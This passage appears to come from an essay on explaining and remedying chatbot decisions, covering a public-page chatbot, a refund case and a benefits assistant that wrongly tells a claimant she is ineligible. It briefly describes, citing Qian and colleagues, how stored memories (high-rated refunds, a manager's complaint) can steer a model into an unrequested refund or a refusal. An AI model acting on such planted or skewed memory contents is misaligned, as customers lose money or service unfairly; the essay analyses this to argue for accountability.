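Mondaq suggests that people rely to a different degree on a chatbot that retrieves office hours on a public page than on one that addresses a customer by name inside her account. That distinction is a sensible starting point, but Air Canada's chatbot was also on a public page. Someone who wastes a bus trip because a chatbot gave her the wrong office hours has a weak claim to an explanation mainly because she loses so little.

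A customer whose refund the model refused has the best claim to an explanation of what it did, because neither a rule in code nor a person made the decision. She might never guess the real cause. In the example from Qian and colleagues, a memory of highly rated refunds led to a refund that nobody had requested, and a note that a manager had complained about generous refunds could lead to a refusal. But if an employee decides the request afresh and can state the reason for that decision, it no longer matters why the model refused.

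In the last case, a retired cleaner with €8,000 in savings asks a benefits office's assistant whether she should apply. The savings limit is €10,000, but the assistant replies that people with savings don't qualify. She doesn't apply, and ten months later she has missed €2,000 in benefits. The office's coded rules would have approved her claim, but they never ran. She has no refusal to appeal, and there was no action for her to confirm or reverse. Of the measures a careful operator might take, only testing the assistant beforehand could have helped her.

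The office needs to tell the claimant that the answer was wrong, that the limit is €10,000, and that it will backdate her claim. Other people probably received similar answers, so the office also has to look for them. It can search its stored conversations without knowing how the model works. But to be confident that the model won't give the same answer in different wording, it also has to find out where the model got it.
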